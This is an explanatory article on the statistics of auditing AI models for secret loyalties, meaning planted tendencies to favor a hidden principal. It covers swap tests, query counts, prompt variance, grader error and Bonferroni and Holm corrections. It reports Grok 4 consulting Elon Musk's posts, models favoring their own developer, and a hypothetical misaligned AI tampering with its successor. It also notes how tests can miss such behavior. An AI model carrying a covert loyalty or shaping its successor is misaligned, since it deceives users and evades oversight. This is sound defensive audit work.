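# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in audits for an unknown favored principal

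## The unknown principal and the list of candidates

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed tendency, deliberately instilled in an AI model, to advance one actor's interests. That actor, the principal, may be a person, a political party, a company or a state. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, give hostile states and AI company executives as examples. They distinguish secret loyalties from open ones, such as a preference stated in a developer's published description of how the model should behave, because open loyalties are at least exposed to market pressure and public scrutiny.

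In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" more narrowly, for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf in a wide range of situations without needing a trigger. The wider definition also covers a model that favors its principal only in particular circumstances, called the loyalty's activation condition.

An auditor looking for such a loyalty usually does not know who the principal is, and this causes most of the statistical trouble. The auditor has to ask the same question about every name on a list of candidates, which may be thousands long.

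The basic tool is the swap test. The auditor writes a prompt with a slot for a name, sends it to the model repeatedly with different names in the slot, and compares the answers. Suppose the prompt asks whether a regulator should open an inquiry into a named official's dealings, and an answer counts as favorable when it advises against the inquiry. A query is one prompt sent and one answer scored. If ordinary names get the favorable outcome in 50% of queries and one name gets it in 60%, that name has an effect of 10 percentage points.

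Even a very large effect does not by itself establish a secret loyalty. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections by Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. The researchers used developer interfaces to ask two models to name one candidate to vote for, without hedging. Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%. Nothing in the reported results suggests that anyone planted either preference to benefit a party. The consumer versions of both products declined to answer the same question, so an auditor also has to decide which version of a model to test.

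### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known deployed case of undisclosed deference to one person is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. The model's visible reasoning log showed that it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel".

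The Decoder reported similar searches for questions about abortion and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango. In AFP's tests, reported in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, Musk came up for certain questions but not in most answers.

xAI explained a few days later that the model, asked what it thinks, reasoned that an AI has no opinion and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, so as to fall in line with the company. The statement, which Fortune (2025) also carried, listed this among "a couple of issues" that xAI had investigated and mitigated. The word "unintended" is not in it, but Kwon and colleagues read it as an acknowledgement that the behavior was unintended. Willison had guessed the same, because the instructions that he got the model to print made no mention of Musk. On that reading Grok 4 did not have a secret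 loyalty in the strict sense, since nobody caused the tendency on purpose. It is still a fair picture of what one could look like from outside.

The discovery was also unusually easy because the log printed Musk's name. An auditor who saw only the one-word answer could not have told whose opinion was behind it, since many public figures would have given the same answer.

Grok 4 deferred to Musk's views on a question even though his name appeared nowhere in the prompt. A swap test measures how the model treats a name placed in the prompt, so a test that inserted the names of Musk and a dozen other executives into the same job reference might have found nothing. An auditor could adapt the method by collecting each candidate's public positions on disputed questions and scoring whether the model's answers match them, though candidates who agree with one another would be hard to tell apart.

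Asking the model directly did not help much either. When AFP asked Grok whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk's opinions, the answer was no. That may have been accurate, given what Willison found in the instructions, but it gave no information about whether Grok consulted Musk's opinions anyway.

When another user asked Grok the same question, which called for a one-word answer, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine", so a single query is weak evidence. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok gave a long answer with a comparison table and did not search for Musk's views. If such a small change in wording can alter the result, a swap test can compare two names only when the prompts are otherwise worded the same.

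A later episode came closer to a comparison between names. In November 2025, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, Grok rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk attributed this to users manipulating the prompts. A swap test could check this kind of explanation. If the wording causes the flattery, the same wording should produce about as much flattery for another executive.

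### The case for enumerating and testing

With Grok, everyone could guess whose name to try. An auditor with no such hint is much worse off. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) could barely distinguish models they had made loyal from ordinary ones unless the auditor already knew the principal. An auditor without a hint therefore has to search for the name.

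Kwon and colleagues think it is feasible to audit for an unknown principal. A secret loyalty serves a specific principal, whereas a model that goes wrong by accident in training may go wrong in any direction. They call this specificity a "tractable defensive foothold". They propose that evaluators take a prioritized set of principals, place the model in scenarios where those principals' interests are at stake, and compare the results with matched controls. A matched control is a name of the same kind that nobody has reason to suspect. For a head of government, it would be the head of government of another country of similar size and reputation.

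Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, estimates the number of plausible principals. He includes senior officials of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, senior officials in the United States and allied governments who might misuse such a model, the leadership of AI companies, and technical insiders with access to the training infrastructure at leading developers. He counts about 25 high-priority principals without the broad class of insiders, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 additional low-priority ones with it. He considers either number manageable and concludes that the defender can "enumerate and test" the candidates, which nobody can do for every way a model might be misaligned.

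He says a developer would benefit considerably from tracing a loyalty back to the attacker, because it could then shut the attacker out and retrain with more confidence. He acknowledges that a state's intelligence service is harder to shut out than an employee.

The argument has considerable merit, because a finite list of names is a far better starting point than an open-ended search for anything suspicious. But Banerjee gives the counts as rough guesses, without deriving them, and the lower one may be too low. Three officials each for the four adversarial states and the United States make 15, which leaves ten places for all allied governments and the executives of all AI companies. His categories cover only individuals, so adding parties, companies and states would lengthen the list. He also makes the argument conditional on tests that are highly realistic and aimed at the misbehavior a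 given principal would want.

However, the upper count includes insiders at all the leading developers, and auditors of one developer's model can probably focus mostly on that developer's own staff.

Whether a list of this length is small enough depends on how many queries each name takes and how many innocent names the tests flag. "Enumerate and test" is best treated as a claim to check against those numbers.

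### Who belongs on the list

An auditor can start the list of candidates by considering who could gain access to the model. Banerjee and Aarne rank the actors who might tamper with a leading AI model and consider states the most likely, because they have the motive, the money and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. The diplomatic damage that exposure would cause holds states back. This ranking suggests listing heads of government, ruling parties, intelligence services and the states themselves as candidates.

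Insiders come next, and Banerjee and Aarne consider them moderately likely candidates. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as ordinary business, and junior engineers, who handle training data and model weights directly and whose actions attract less notice. They consider terrorist organizations moderately likely to try and less likely than states to succeed. Such groups have no inside access, but part of a model's training data comes from the public internet, so lack of access is not enough to remove a candidate from the list.

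Criminals seeking money rank low, since stealing the model or holding a company's files to ransom pays better. Banerjee and Aarne also include a misaligned AI system that tampers with its successor to pass on its own goals, an actor that fits badly on any list of names. An auditor who takes that possibility seriously would have to add AI models to the candidates or look for this threat by another method.

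Listing candidates by access alone would give the wrong list, however, because the person who tampers with the model may not be the one who benefits. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service works for a state, and the model may never favor the engineer's own name. Banerjee and Aarne mention a financial version, in which an attacker buys certain securities and then makes a model overly optimistic about them, though they think this isn't lucrative enough to justify the effort. In that case, a swap test on company names would flag a publicly traded company whose managers know nothing about the tampering. The list therefore also needs to include those who would profit if the model favored them.

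The model's developer and its chief executive belong on the list under both headings, but they can also score high for innocent reasons. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers added a line to the models' instructions stating either their true identity or a false one. In one comparison, the average share of answers preferring GPT to Claude was 91% with the true identity and below 1% with the false one. Preferences between AI companies and between their chief executives also shifted with the stated identity.

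An auditor should therefore record any statement in the model's instructions about who made it. To tell an ordinary attachment of this kind from a planted one, the auditor needs a reference model, meaning one believed to be free of the loyalty, such as the base model the developer started from.

A candidate is an actor, but the slot is filled with a string of characters, and many strings may refer to the same actor. Banerjee imagines a model whose principal is Kim Jong Un. It behaves normally in 99% of queries and nudges users toward North Korea's framing when they discuss sanctions, nuclear policy or the Korean peninsula. The favor might appear when the slot contains his name in English, his name in Korean script, "the Supreme Leader", the Workers' Party of Korea, or "DPRK" but not "North Korea".

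The auditor can pool all these forms under one candidate or test each separately, and both choices have a cost. Say that a candidate has four forms, that queries are spread evenly over them, and that the loyalty attaches to one form only, with an effect of 10 points. Pooling shrinks the measured effect to 2.5 points, which is much harder to see. Testing each form separately turns 2,000 candidates into 8,000 tests. (Both figures are plain arithmetic on those assumptions.)

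Shell companies raise a similar problem that is harder to solve completely. A principal who wants contracts may arrange for the model to favor a supplier or an investment fund that he controls through intermediaries. Auditors can use ownership records to find some of these entities and add each to the list as a separate candidate. If the audit flags an unknown holding company, the auditors then investigate who is behind it.

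Some principals will be too obscure for the model to recognize, especially among the technical insiders who make up most of Banerjee's longer count. If an engineer's name appears only a handful of times in the training data, or belongs to several people, the name alone may not be enough for the model to identify the engineer. The loyalty might instead attach to a description, such as the person's job title or employer. Adding the description to the prompt helps, provided that the control names get equally detailed descriptions. Otherwise, a difference in the model's responses could reflect the added detail rather than loyalty.

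Some principals will not be on the list, and no number of queries makes up for that. If the list has a 90% chance of containing the principal, and the test catches a listed principal 80% of the time, the overall chance of catching the principal is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A longer list is more likely to contain the principal, but it also includes more innocent people, each of whom could cause a false alarm.

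### Two thousand names at the 5% level

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 candidates, the top of Banerjee's range, and the model favors exactly one of them. An ordinary name gets the favorable outcome in 50% of queries, and the favored name gets it in 60%. This example is invented, so all figures computed from it, here and later, are arithmetic on its assumptions, not measurements.

For each candidate, the auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the model does not favor this name. Suppose a name gets 60 favorable answers in 100 independent queries. If the null hypothesis is true, a result of 60 or more happens by chance about 2.8% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis holds. People often misread it as the probability that the model does not favor the name. A common convention is to flag a name when its p-value is at or below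 5%, so this name gets flagged.

The power of a test is the probability that it flags a candidate whom the model favors. The auditor in the example wants 80% power, and so accepts a one-in-five chance of missing the principal even if the principal is on the list.

A 5% significance threshold is tolerable when the auditor tests a single suspect. An innocent suspect has a one in twenty chance of being falsely flagged, and the auditor can look again. But if one of 2,000 candidates is the principal, testing them all at this threshold will falsely flag about 100 of the other 1,999. At most one of the flagged people, parties, companies and states is the principal.

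Picking the highest-scoring name would probably identify the wrong principal. With 100 queries per name, the favored name averages 60 favorable answers, but about 57 non-favored names reach 60 or more by chance, and three or four of those reach at least 65.

The length of the list makes a great difference, as the table shows for Banerjee's three counts. The table assumes that each list contains one favored name and that each test has 80% power at exactly the 5% level. The fourth column also assumes that the tests are independent.

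| Candidates | Innocent names | Expected false flags | Chance of at least one false flag | Favored name as a share of expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 1.2 | 71% | 40% |
| 500 | 499 | 25 | nearly 100% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 1,999 | 100 | nearly 100% | 0.8% |

An auditor with 25 candidates gets a couple of flagged names and can investigate both by hand. On the longest list, a flag alone is almost no evidence that a candidate is the favored principal.

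Statisticians use two standard error rates to express how much false flagging an investigator will tolerate. The family-wise error rate, which the fourth column gives, is the probability of flagging at least one innocent candidate on the list. An auditor who intends to publish accusations would want it very low. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of flagged candidates who are innocent, counted as zero when the test flags nobody. It suits an auditor who treats flags as leads for further work and can accept a few false ones. In the example with 2,000 names, the FDR is about 99%.

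The auditor can lower either rate by requiring stronger evidence before flagging any name. The favored name must then meet the stricter threshold too, and at an effect of 10 points it will often fail to do so unless the auditor runs more queries.

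## How many queries one name needs

Before setting a threshold for the whole list, the auditor needs to know how many queries it takes to test a single name at the ordinary 5% level. In the running example, it takes about 155. This figure comes from a short formula whose assumptions a real audit can easily violate.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose the auditor sends n queries with the candidate's name in the slot and records the share of favorable answers. Even if the model treats this candidate like anyone else, chance will usually move the share a few points away from 50%. The typical size of this deviation, called the standard error, is √(variance / n), where the variance is that of a single answer's score. If a favorable answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a favorable answer. At p = 0.5 the variance is 0.25, so a hundred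 queries give a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of flagging an innocent name. When n is large, the share approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which exceeds its mean by 1.645 standard errors or more 5% of the time. So the auditor flags a name only if its share is at least 1.645 standard errors above 50%. This multiplier is z_α. The auditor also wants an 80% chance of flagging the favored name, whose share centers on 60%. For that, 60% has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the flagging line, and this second multiplier is z_β. The effect must span both distances:

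effect = (z_α + z_β) × √(variance / n)

Rearranging gives the number of queries:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × variance / effect²

In the example, (1.645 + 0.842)² is 6.18, and 6.18 × 0.25 / 0.10² comes to about 155.

The number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the number. An effect of 20 points takes 39 queries, one of 5 points about 620, and one of 2.5 points nearly 2,500. At this threshold, pooling the forms for the candidate with four name forms (an effect of 2.5 points) therefore takes nearly 2,500 queries, while testing each form separately takes 155 queries per form, or about 620 in all. However, separate testing adds three more chances of a false flag.

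The test is one-sided, so it detects only names the model treats better than average. An auditor who also wants to detect hostility, say toward the principal's rivals, has to replace 1.645 with 1.96 and needs 197 queries.

The figure of 155 also assumes that the auditor knows the rate for ordinary names almost exactly. This is reasonable on a long list, because the other 1,999 candidates supply about 310,000 answers. If the auditor instead compares the candidate with a single matched control, the control's chance variation doubles the variance, and each name needs about 310 queries.

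Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this calculation for language model evaluations, and much of the later work on evaluation statistics builds on his paper. He compares two models on a shared set of questions. An auditor can use the same mathematics to compare two names instead.

### Many prompts or many repeats

The formula assumes that all 155 queries are independent. If an auditor has only a few good prompts and reaches 155 by sending each one many times, the queries are no longer independent and the calculation changes.

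A model normally samples its answers at random, so the same prompt can produce both favorable and unfavorable ones. Repeating the prompt averages out this variation. But a name's effect may also differ between prompts. The model might favor an official by 20 points when asked whether to open an inquiry, but not when asked whether to hire him. Repeating a prompt does not average out this difference, because every repeat includes the same prompt-specific effect.

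If the auditor sends m prompts k times each, the variance of the average effect is

between-prompt variance / m + within-prompt variance / (mk)

Miller derives the same split and concludes that further repeats barely reduce the variance once the within-prompt part, divided by k, is small compared with the between-prompt part. In his example, scores are yes-or-no and questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

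For the running example, we assume that a name's effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, around a mean of 10 points for the favored name and zero for an ordinary name. The between-prompt variance is then 0.10², or 0.01. A single answer still has a total variance of 0.25, which leaves 0.24 within prompts.

| Times each prompt is sent (k) | Prompts needed (m) | Queries per name | Design effect |
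|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 155 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 81 | 162 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 36 | 180 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 22 | 220 | 1.36 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 2.96 |
| Exact answer probabilities | 7 | 7 readings | n/a |

The last column shows how many times as many queries the repeated design needs as one with a fresh prompt for every query, before rounding up to whole prompts. Survey statisticians compute this ratio as 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of total variance that lies between prompts. In the example, ρ is 0.01 / 0.25, or 0.04.

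Using each prompt once takes the fewest queries, with 310,000 for the whole list against 440,000 for 22 prompts sent ten times each. The number of prompts needed also stays at 155 however much the effect varies between prompts, because the total variance of a yes-or-no answer near 50% is always about 0.25. The repeated designs depend on the between-prompt variation, which the auditor may have guessed. If the effect varies by 20 points across prompts rather than 10, ten repeats call for 38 prompts instead of 22. The drawback of using each prompt once is that the auditor must write 155 realistic prompts, but the same prompts can be used for every name on the list.

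The prompts also have to differ in substance. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a small open model's score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The intraclass correlation among variants of one template was about 0.74, so a new variant added little information. For programming tasks from the same code repository, the correlation was only about 0.04.

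The textbook formula also underestimated the increase in the standard deviation on the mathematics problems, by 13 to 21%. The error disappeared when Qiu accounted for how the problems had been drawn from a limited pool. An auditor who turns ten templates into 155 prompts by changing the ministry and the date should therefore count templates rather than prompts. Qiu's correlations concern scores rather than differences between names, so the increase in the standard deviation may well be smaller in a swap test.

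### Why one prompt can never settle it

Suppose an auditor sends one prompt 1,000 times for every name. If he ignores the variation between prompts, he computes a standard error of 1.6 points and flags any name that scores at least 2.6 points above average. But by the assumption above, an innocent name's effect on this one prompt has a standard deviation of 10 points. About 40% of innocent names will therefore exceed the threshold, producing roughly 800 false flags on the list. More repeats move the threshold closer to the average, and the share of innocent names flagged rises toward half.

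If the auditor uses the correct standard error of about 10 points, the false-flag rate returns to 5%, but power drops to about 26%. More repeats barely change the power, because the variance can't fall below the 0.01 that comes from differences between prompts.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same thing in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He had language models judge the same contests and computed 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording of the instructions. These intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time. Coverage was reasonable with 100 contests but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the intervals kept narrowing around the average for that one judge and wording.

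Whether the variation between prompts matters depends on the claim. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Similarly, an auditor can repeat one prompt to establish that the model favors an official on that exact prompt, but needs a sample of prompts to establish that it favors the official in general.

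### Pairing names on shared prompts

A swap test also needs fewer queries because it uses the same prompts for every name. Some prompts draw more favorable answers than others regardless of the name, and comparing names within each prompt removes this variation.

Say that the favorable rate for ordinary names averages 50% but varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each prompt goes out ten times. With separate prompts for each candidate, the auditor needs 44 of them to reach 80% power. With shared prompts the common variation cancels and 19 are enough. (Both figures keep the other assumptions of the running example.)

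Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, so it helps more when the scores are more strongly correlated. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of his paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores. One model's scores for two ordinary names should be at least as strongly correlated, though this is a guess.

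Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the combined benefit of pairing and averaging, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

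Wang also found that randomness in the answers usually exceeded the variation between questions once he paired them. For two models trained from the same checkpoint and compared on programming tasks, the question part of the standard error was about a sixth of the answer part. The ratio of about one to five assumed in the running example is therefore not unreasonable for comparisons between very similar things. However, all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and whether an official is fit for office is a different kind of question.

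For each prompt, the auditor subtracts the ordinary names' favorable rate from the candidate's rate. The average of these m differences estimates the effect, and their standard deviation divided by √m is the estimate's standard error. Each prompt thus counts as one observation, however often the auditor sent it. When every prompt has the same number of repeats, this standard error is almost identical to the clustered standard error that Miller recommends, a formula from the social sciences that allows for correlation within groups of related observations. Ignoring that correlation can make the standard error far too small. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller's clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

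### Token probabilities, temperature and nondeterminism

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt calls for a bare "yes" or "no", the auditor can sometimes read the probability of "yes" directly instead of estimating it from repeated answers. Miller recommends this where possible because it eliminates the within-prompt variance. In the running example, this reduces the number of prompts needed to 7.

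The method works only if the developer exposes the probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first. Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's posts while it was reasoning, so a test that forced an immediate one-word answer could have missed the behavior. If a model reasons before answering, auditors can fall back on repeated sampling.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, as a way to avoid repeated queries. At temperature zero the model always picks its most likely token, so a 51% chance of "yes" and a 99% chance both become a certain "yes". Suppose ordinary names get "yes" with a probability of 70% on some prompt and the favored name gets it with 80%. At temperature zero both get it every time, so the difference disappears. On other prompts the rounding exaggerates small differences. In one of Miller's examples, removing the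 randomness in the answers triples the variance between questions.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make answers fully repeatable. Messing cites a 2025 result by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of up to nine points, purely because of the computing infrastructure. Rounding errors can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling, and a tiny difference early in an answer can change everything after it.

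If this noise affects each query independently, it is part of the within-prompt variance, which the 155 queries already allow for. But drift over time can bias the comparison between names. If the auditor tests one executive on Monday and another on Thursday, and the developer changes something on Wednesday, the change will look like a difference between the executives. The auditor can protect against this by sending the queries for all the names in random order.

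### How much wording matters in current models

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. The evidence on newer models is more mixed.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of established benchmarks without changing their meaning. On six multiple-choice tests, the worst of the typing errors and spacing changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. The researchers attribute more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' correctness to the form of the prompt, and about half in most of the open models. They ran each version only once, so these shares include ordinary randomness in the answers and are upper bounds. They also ran GPT-5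 with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look more fragile than it is in normal use.

Other results are reassuring. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports no significant overall difference between three styles of prompt for any of eight models on more than 1,000 law school admission questions, though the frontier models scored 97 to 99%, which leaves little room for a difference. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. He had excluded a fifth wording that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off responses. Including it and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from under 3% to 70%, so one badly written prompt can matter more than the differences among reasonable ones.

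A model's average accuracy can also stay stable while its answers to individual questions change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) studied 13 models and found that paraphrasing usually changed overall accuracy only modestly, but the share of questions on which a model switched between right and wrong reached more than 23%.

Swap tests mostly ask for judgments and recommendations, and wording seems to matter more in tasks without a correct answer. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of what models invent, gives Mistral Large 4 a mean of 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of creative answers to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling from the same model.

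Most of these figures overstate the auditor's problem in one respect. If a rewording makes the model more lenient toward everybody, using the same prompts for every name cancels the change. Only a rewording that helps some names more than others adds to the between-prompt variance. The nearest measured quantity is the interaction between model and prompt, which accounted for another 12% of the variance in originality, slightly more than repeated sampling did. If names behaved like this, ρ would be about 0.5, and an audit that sends each prompt ten times would need about 85 prompts instead of 22. The comparison is loose, because two models surely differ more in how they react to a change of prompt than one model does when given two different names.

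It is better to measure the variation than to borrow an estimate from other tasks. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a design for opinion questions that an auditor could copy. It asks each question ten times in one wording to measure sampling noise, then once in each of 30 wordings at temperature zero to measure noise from the prompt. If a model mostly refuses to answer, the design records the sampling noise as undefined instead of zero, so that refusals aren't counted as perfect consistency. Because temperature zero can push probabilities near 50% to 0 or 1, an auditor would do better to leave the temperature unchanged in both parts and subtract the sampling noise from the variation across wordings.

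### Small numbers of prompts

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) to justify a normal approximation, which is poor when there are few observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true values and checked how often the usual intervals contained them. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. If a model got every question right, the interval shrank to a single point, wrongly implying no uncertainty. Clustered and paired versions of the intervals also had less than nominal coverage.

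For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula that works well in small samples, or a simple Bayesian calculation. Miller considers the normal approximation adequate when there are many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues also accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

With 155 different prompts and a rate near 50%, the approximation causes little error. The auditor can avoid it by computing the exact probability of each count. An exact test at the 5% level flags a name with 89 or more favorable answers out of 155. Because counts are whole numbers, the test's actual false-flag rate is 3.9%, and its power is about 77% instead of 80%. A few more queries bring the power back to 80%.

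Designs with few prompts are more prone to error because the sample size is the number of prompts. Twenty-two prompts sent ten times each give 22 observations, not 220. With 7 prompts, the auditor has to estimate the standard deviation of the differences from seven numbers. If he keeps the multiplier of 1.645, the actual false-flag rate is 7.6%, which gives about 150 false flags on the list instead of 100. The t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation, raises the multiplier to 1.94. Power then falls to about 75%, and an eighth prompt restores it to just over 80%. These figures assume that the name's effects follow a bell curve across prompts, which seven prompts can't confirm. A loyalty that shows only in rare circumstances would badly violate that assumption.

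An auditor can get around this difficulty by using the other names on the list. In Qiu's tests, resampling whole templates within the evaluated set gave intervals that were too narrow when there were only ten templates, with 85% coverage. Widening the ordinary intervals with a correlation estimated from separate pilot data gave coverage of 93% to 98%. An auditor with 2,000 candidates can make a similar correction without extra queries, by measuring how much the effects of the other 1,999 names vary from prompt to prompt and using that variation to set each candidate's flagging threshold. This may understate how much the favored name's effect varies, which affects the power but not the rate of false flags.

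### Mistakes by the grader

Free-text answers have to be graded as favorable or not. With hundreds of thousands of answers, the grader is normally another language model, and it makes mistakes.

Suppose the grader marks a fraction a of favorable answers as unfavorable and a fraction b of unfavorable answers as favorable. A name whose true favorable rate is p then has a recorded rate of p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b, which equals b + p(1 − a − b). Subtracting the recorded rate for ordinary names cancels the constant b, so the recorded effect is the true effect multiplied by (1 − a − b).

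If the grader is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, the 10-point effect shrinks to 8 points. The recorded rate for ordinary names stays at 50%, so the variance doesn't change, but the smaller effect raises the number of queries needed from 155 to 242. Errors of 20% in each direction shrink the effect to 6 points and require about 430 queries, nearly three times as many as with an error-free grader.

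Messing's analysis suggests the choice of judge deserves more attention than it usually gets. He had three models judge 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5%. He projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

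The first of these figures matters less in a swap test, because a strict grader is strict with every name and the strictness cancels when the names are compared. Disagreement about particular responses doesn't cancel. Using several graders reduces it but doesn't show which grader is right. To find that out, the auditor needs a sample of responses that people have graded.

Grading errors that depend on the name are worse than errors that don't. If the grader reads the same sentence more charitably when it is about a famous executive, the audit will record an effect that the model doesn't have, and more queries will only make that effect look more certain. The auditor can replace the name in each answer with a neutral placeholder before grading, although job titles or well-known events in a long answer may still identify the person. Asking the model for a fixed choice, such as "open an inquiry"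 or "do not", removes the need for a grader but makes the prompt less realistic.

If the grader errs 10% of the time in each direction, each name needs 242 queries, so auditing 2,000 names takes 484,000 queries. At the 5% significance threshold, the audit would still flag about 100 names that the model does not favor.

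## Controlling false flags across the whole list

The auditor needs a stricter threshold to avoid most of those 100 false flags. Some standard rules for setting it limit the family-wise error rate, and others limit the false discovery rate.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 2,000 candidates and a target of 5%, the auditor flags a name only if its p-value is at most 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025. The chance of flagging at least one of the 1,999 innocent names can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is just under 5%. This limit on the family-wise error rate holds no matter how the scores are related. If the tests are independent, the actual rate is 4.9%, so the correction is only slightly stricter than necessary.

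Holm's method improves on this slightly. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/2,000. If it is at or below that threshold, he flags that name and compares the next p-value with 0.05/1,999, then the next with 0.05/1,998, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

The looser thresholds still keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Suppose the list has N₀ innocent names. Until Holm's method flags one of them, all N₀ remain unflagged, so the threshold is at most 0.05/N₀. The chance that any innocent name has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

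Holm's method never flags fewer names than Bonferroni and needs no extra queries, so auditors have little reason not to use it. But when the model favors only one name, Holm's method has no advantage over Bonferroni. Once the auditor has flagged that name, the threshold for the remaining names rises only from 0.000025 to 0.00002501.

### The price in queries

At Bonferroni's threshold, the multiplier z_α in the sample-size formula rises from 1.645 to 4.056, and (4.056 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / 0.10² comes to about 600 queries, compared with 155 at the 5% level. The whole list takes 1.2 million. (An exact test flags a name with 351 or more favorable answers out of 600 and has a power of about 79%.)

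The table gives the cost for lists of different lengths, with the same 10-point effect, 80% power and a 5% family-wise error rate.

| Candidates | Threshold for each name | Queries per name | Queries in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 155 | 155 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 346 | 8,650 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 520 | 260,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.000025 | 600 | 1,200,000 |

In a longer list, the additional names increase the total number of queries far more than the stricter threshold does. A list of 2,000 has 80 times as many names as a list of 25, but each name needs only 1.7 times as many queries. The tail of the normal curve falls so steeply that a slightly higher multiplier prevents many false flags. Even with 20,000 candidates, each name would need only about 731 queries, although the whole list would take 14.6 million.

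An auditor who is short of queries should therefore first consider shortening the list. Cutting it from 2,000 names to 1,000 saves about 640,000 queries, whereas accepting a family-wise error rate of 10% instead of 5% saves only about 80,000. But the audit will miss the principal if the cut removes that name. The auditor can also give more likely suspects a larger share of the 5% error rate, as long as the shares still add up to 5%.

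These query counts assume a perfect grader. A grader that errs 10% of the time in each direction raises the 600 queries to about 940 and the total to 1.9 million. The counts also assume that the auditor fixes the number of queries in advance. An auditor who wants to stop as soon as a result looks convincing needs a different measure of evidence, such as e-values, which remain valid whenever the auditor stops.

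### Shuffling names to find the highest chance score

Small errors in the assumed distribution matter much more at a threshold of 0.000025 than at 5%. For example, an auditor who reads exact answer probabilities needs 24 prompts at the stricter threshold instead of 7. If he estimates each name's standard deviation from its own 24 differences but keeps the normal multiplier of 4.056, the chance of at least one false flag is about 39%. The t-distribution would raise the multiplier to about 5.

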